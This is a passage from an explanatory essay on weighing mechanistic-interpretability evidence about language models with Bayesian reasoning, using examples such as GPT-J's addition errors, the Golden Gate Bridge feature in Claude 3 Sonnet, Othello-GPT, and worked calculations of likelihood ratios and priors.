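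That calculation overstates how strong the evidence would be in a real model. Nearly half of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too low, for reasons other than forgotten carries. If disruption produced the same pattern of errors, an answer of 75 would be only about twice as probable under the school algorithm as under disruption. A precise prediction therefore favours an explanation only to the extent that the rival makes the predicted result less likely.

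Errors are most informative when one explanation connects them. Suppose a model gets four sums wrong and each answer is ten too low. If the errors are separate accidents, each with a probability of one in ten, the probability of all four is one in 10,000. If a single fault in the carry causes all four, and the fault itself has a probability of one in ten, the probability of all four is also one in ten. Both explanations make any one error equally likely, but the single fault makes the whole set 1,000 times as probable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue co-explanation and measure it as

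$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\ldots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}$$

It is zero for the separate accidents and $\log 1000$ for the broken carry.

Economy guards against explanations that can absorb any result, such as an unlimited set of heuristics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures its complexity. An extra heuristic has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the complexity. As with description length, the result depends on how we measure complexity. Most mechanistic explanations also don't assign probabilities to a model's outputs, so researchers have to supply these before they can use any of the formulas. Compact proofs avoid this last problem because they give a guarantee about the model's accuracy instead.

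### When does a mechanism merit a richer description?

If the evidence favours a general mechanism, we still have to decide whether to describe it in psychological terms. Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding of something if it has a feature that connects the different ways that thing can appear. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links features into particular facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding if a compact circuit connects those facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise them.

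Beckmann and Queloz's main example of conceptual understanding is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The feature responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. Beckmann and Queloz accept that a feature could do all this and merely correlate with the bridge, so they also require it to play a causal role. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude claimed to be the bridge.

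That experiment is weak evidence for the causal role they need. As Joshi and colleagues also stress, steering shows only that researchers can control the output, and the feature would never reach ten times its normal maximum without it. A better test would use ordinary values, swapping those of the feature and its Brooklyn Bridge counterpart between prompts about the two bridges. If the answers about the city, colour and opening year all changed to match, that would be much stronger evidence that Claude normally uses the feature to think about the bridge.

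The levels also don't show how general a mechanism is. Othello-GPT tracks the changing state of a board, which fits the second level, but it may do so with many rules that each apply to only a few squares. A label such as "state-of-the-world understanding" is therefore most informative when it is reported with the range of inputs on which researchers have tested the mechanism.

### Combining the evidence

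Bayes' rule shows how several results combine. Suppose we initially give a one in five chance to the rich explanation that a model has a general method of addition, so the odds are 1 to 4. The model then succeeds on sums that its developers left out of training, which is three times as probable under the rich explanation as under the minimal one. An intervention also has the effect that the rich explanation predicts, and we judge this five times as probable under the rich explanation. The new odds are

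$$\frac14\times3\times5=3.75$$

which makes the probability of the rich explanation $3.75/4.75$, or 79 per cent.

The ratio of 5 might come from expecting the intervention to succeed with a probability of 0.9 if the rich explanation is true and 0.18 if it isn't. But suppose a matched null, fitted with scrambled labels, succeeds 75 per cent of the time. If that is also how often the real intervention would succeed without a general method, the ratio is only $0.9/0.75=1.2$. The odds become

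$$\frac14\times3\times1.2=0.9$$

and the probability falls to 47 per cent. The left-out sums alone would have brought it to 43 per cent, so the intervention now contributes very little.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent once we know which explanation is true. This often fails, because "the minimal explanation" can cover several mechanisms. Suppose the 80 per cent we gave it consists of 50 per cent for a lookup table and 30 per cent for the last-digit and size rules, and that the intervention lowers the answers to many unrelated sums by ten. A general method could produce this result if the altered state held a carry, and the two rules could produce it if that state held the rough size, but the table couldn't.

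| Result | General method | Lookup table | Two rules | Average of table and rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on left-out sums | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Success of the intervention | 0.9 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The averages give the ratios of 3 and 5 that we started with, but multiplying them counts the elimination of the table twice. Success on the left-out sums already eliminates the table, which leaves the two rules as the only minimal explanation. The ratio for the intervention is then $0.9/0.48$, or about 1.9, and the probability of the rich explanation is 58 per cent instead of 79, even before we consider the null.

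People who accept the same ratios can still disagree about the conclusion because they started from different priors:

| Initial probability of the rich explanation (%) | After both results (%) | With the ratio reduced by the null (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 7 |
| 20 | 79 | 47 |
| 50 | 94 | 78 |

Someone who began at 2 per cent would need a combined likelihood ratio of about 184 to reach 79 per cent. People who began with different probabilities will eventually come close to agreeing if further evidence keeps favouring the same explanation and nobody began at zero.

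They may not accept the same ratios, though. Someone who never took the lookup table seriously would compare the general method only with the two rules, so success on the left-out sums would have a ratio of $0.9/0.8$, or about 1.1, instead of 3. To persuade that person, researchers need an experiment where the general method and the two rules predict different results. They could copy the altered state from 52 + 14 into 47 + 38. If the state held a carry, the school algorithm would give 75. If it held the rough size, the two rules would give 65, because the copied size would put the answer between 60 and 68 and the last digit would still be 5.
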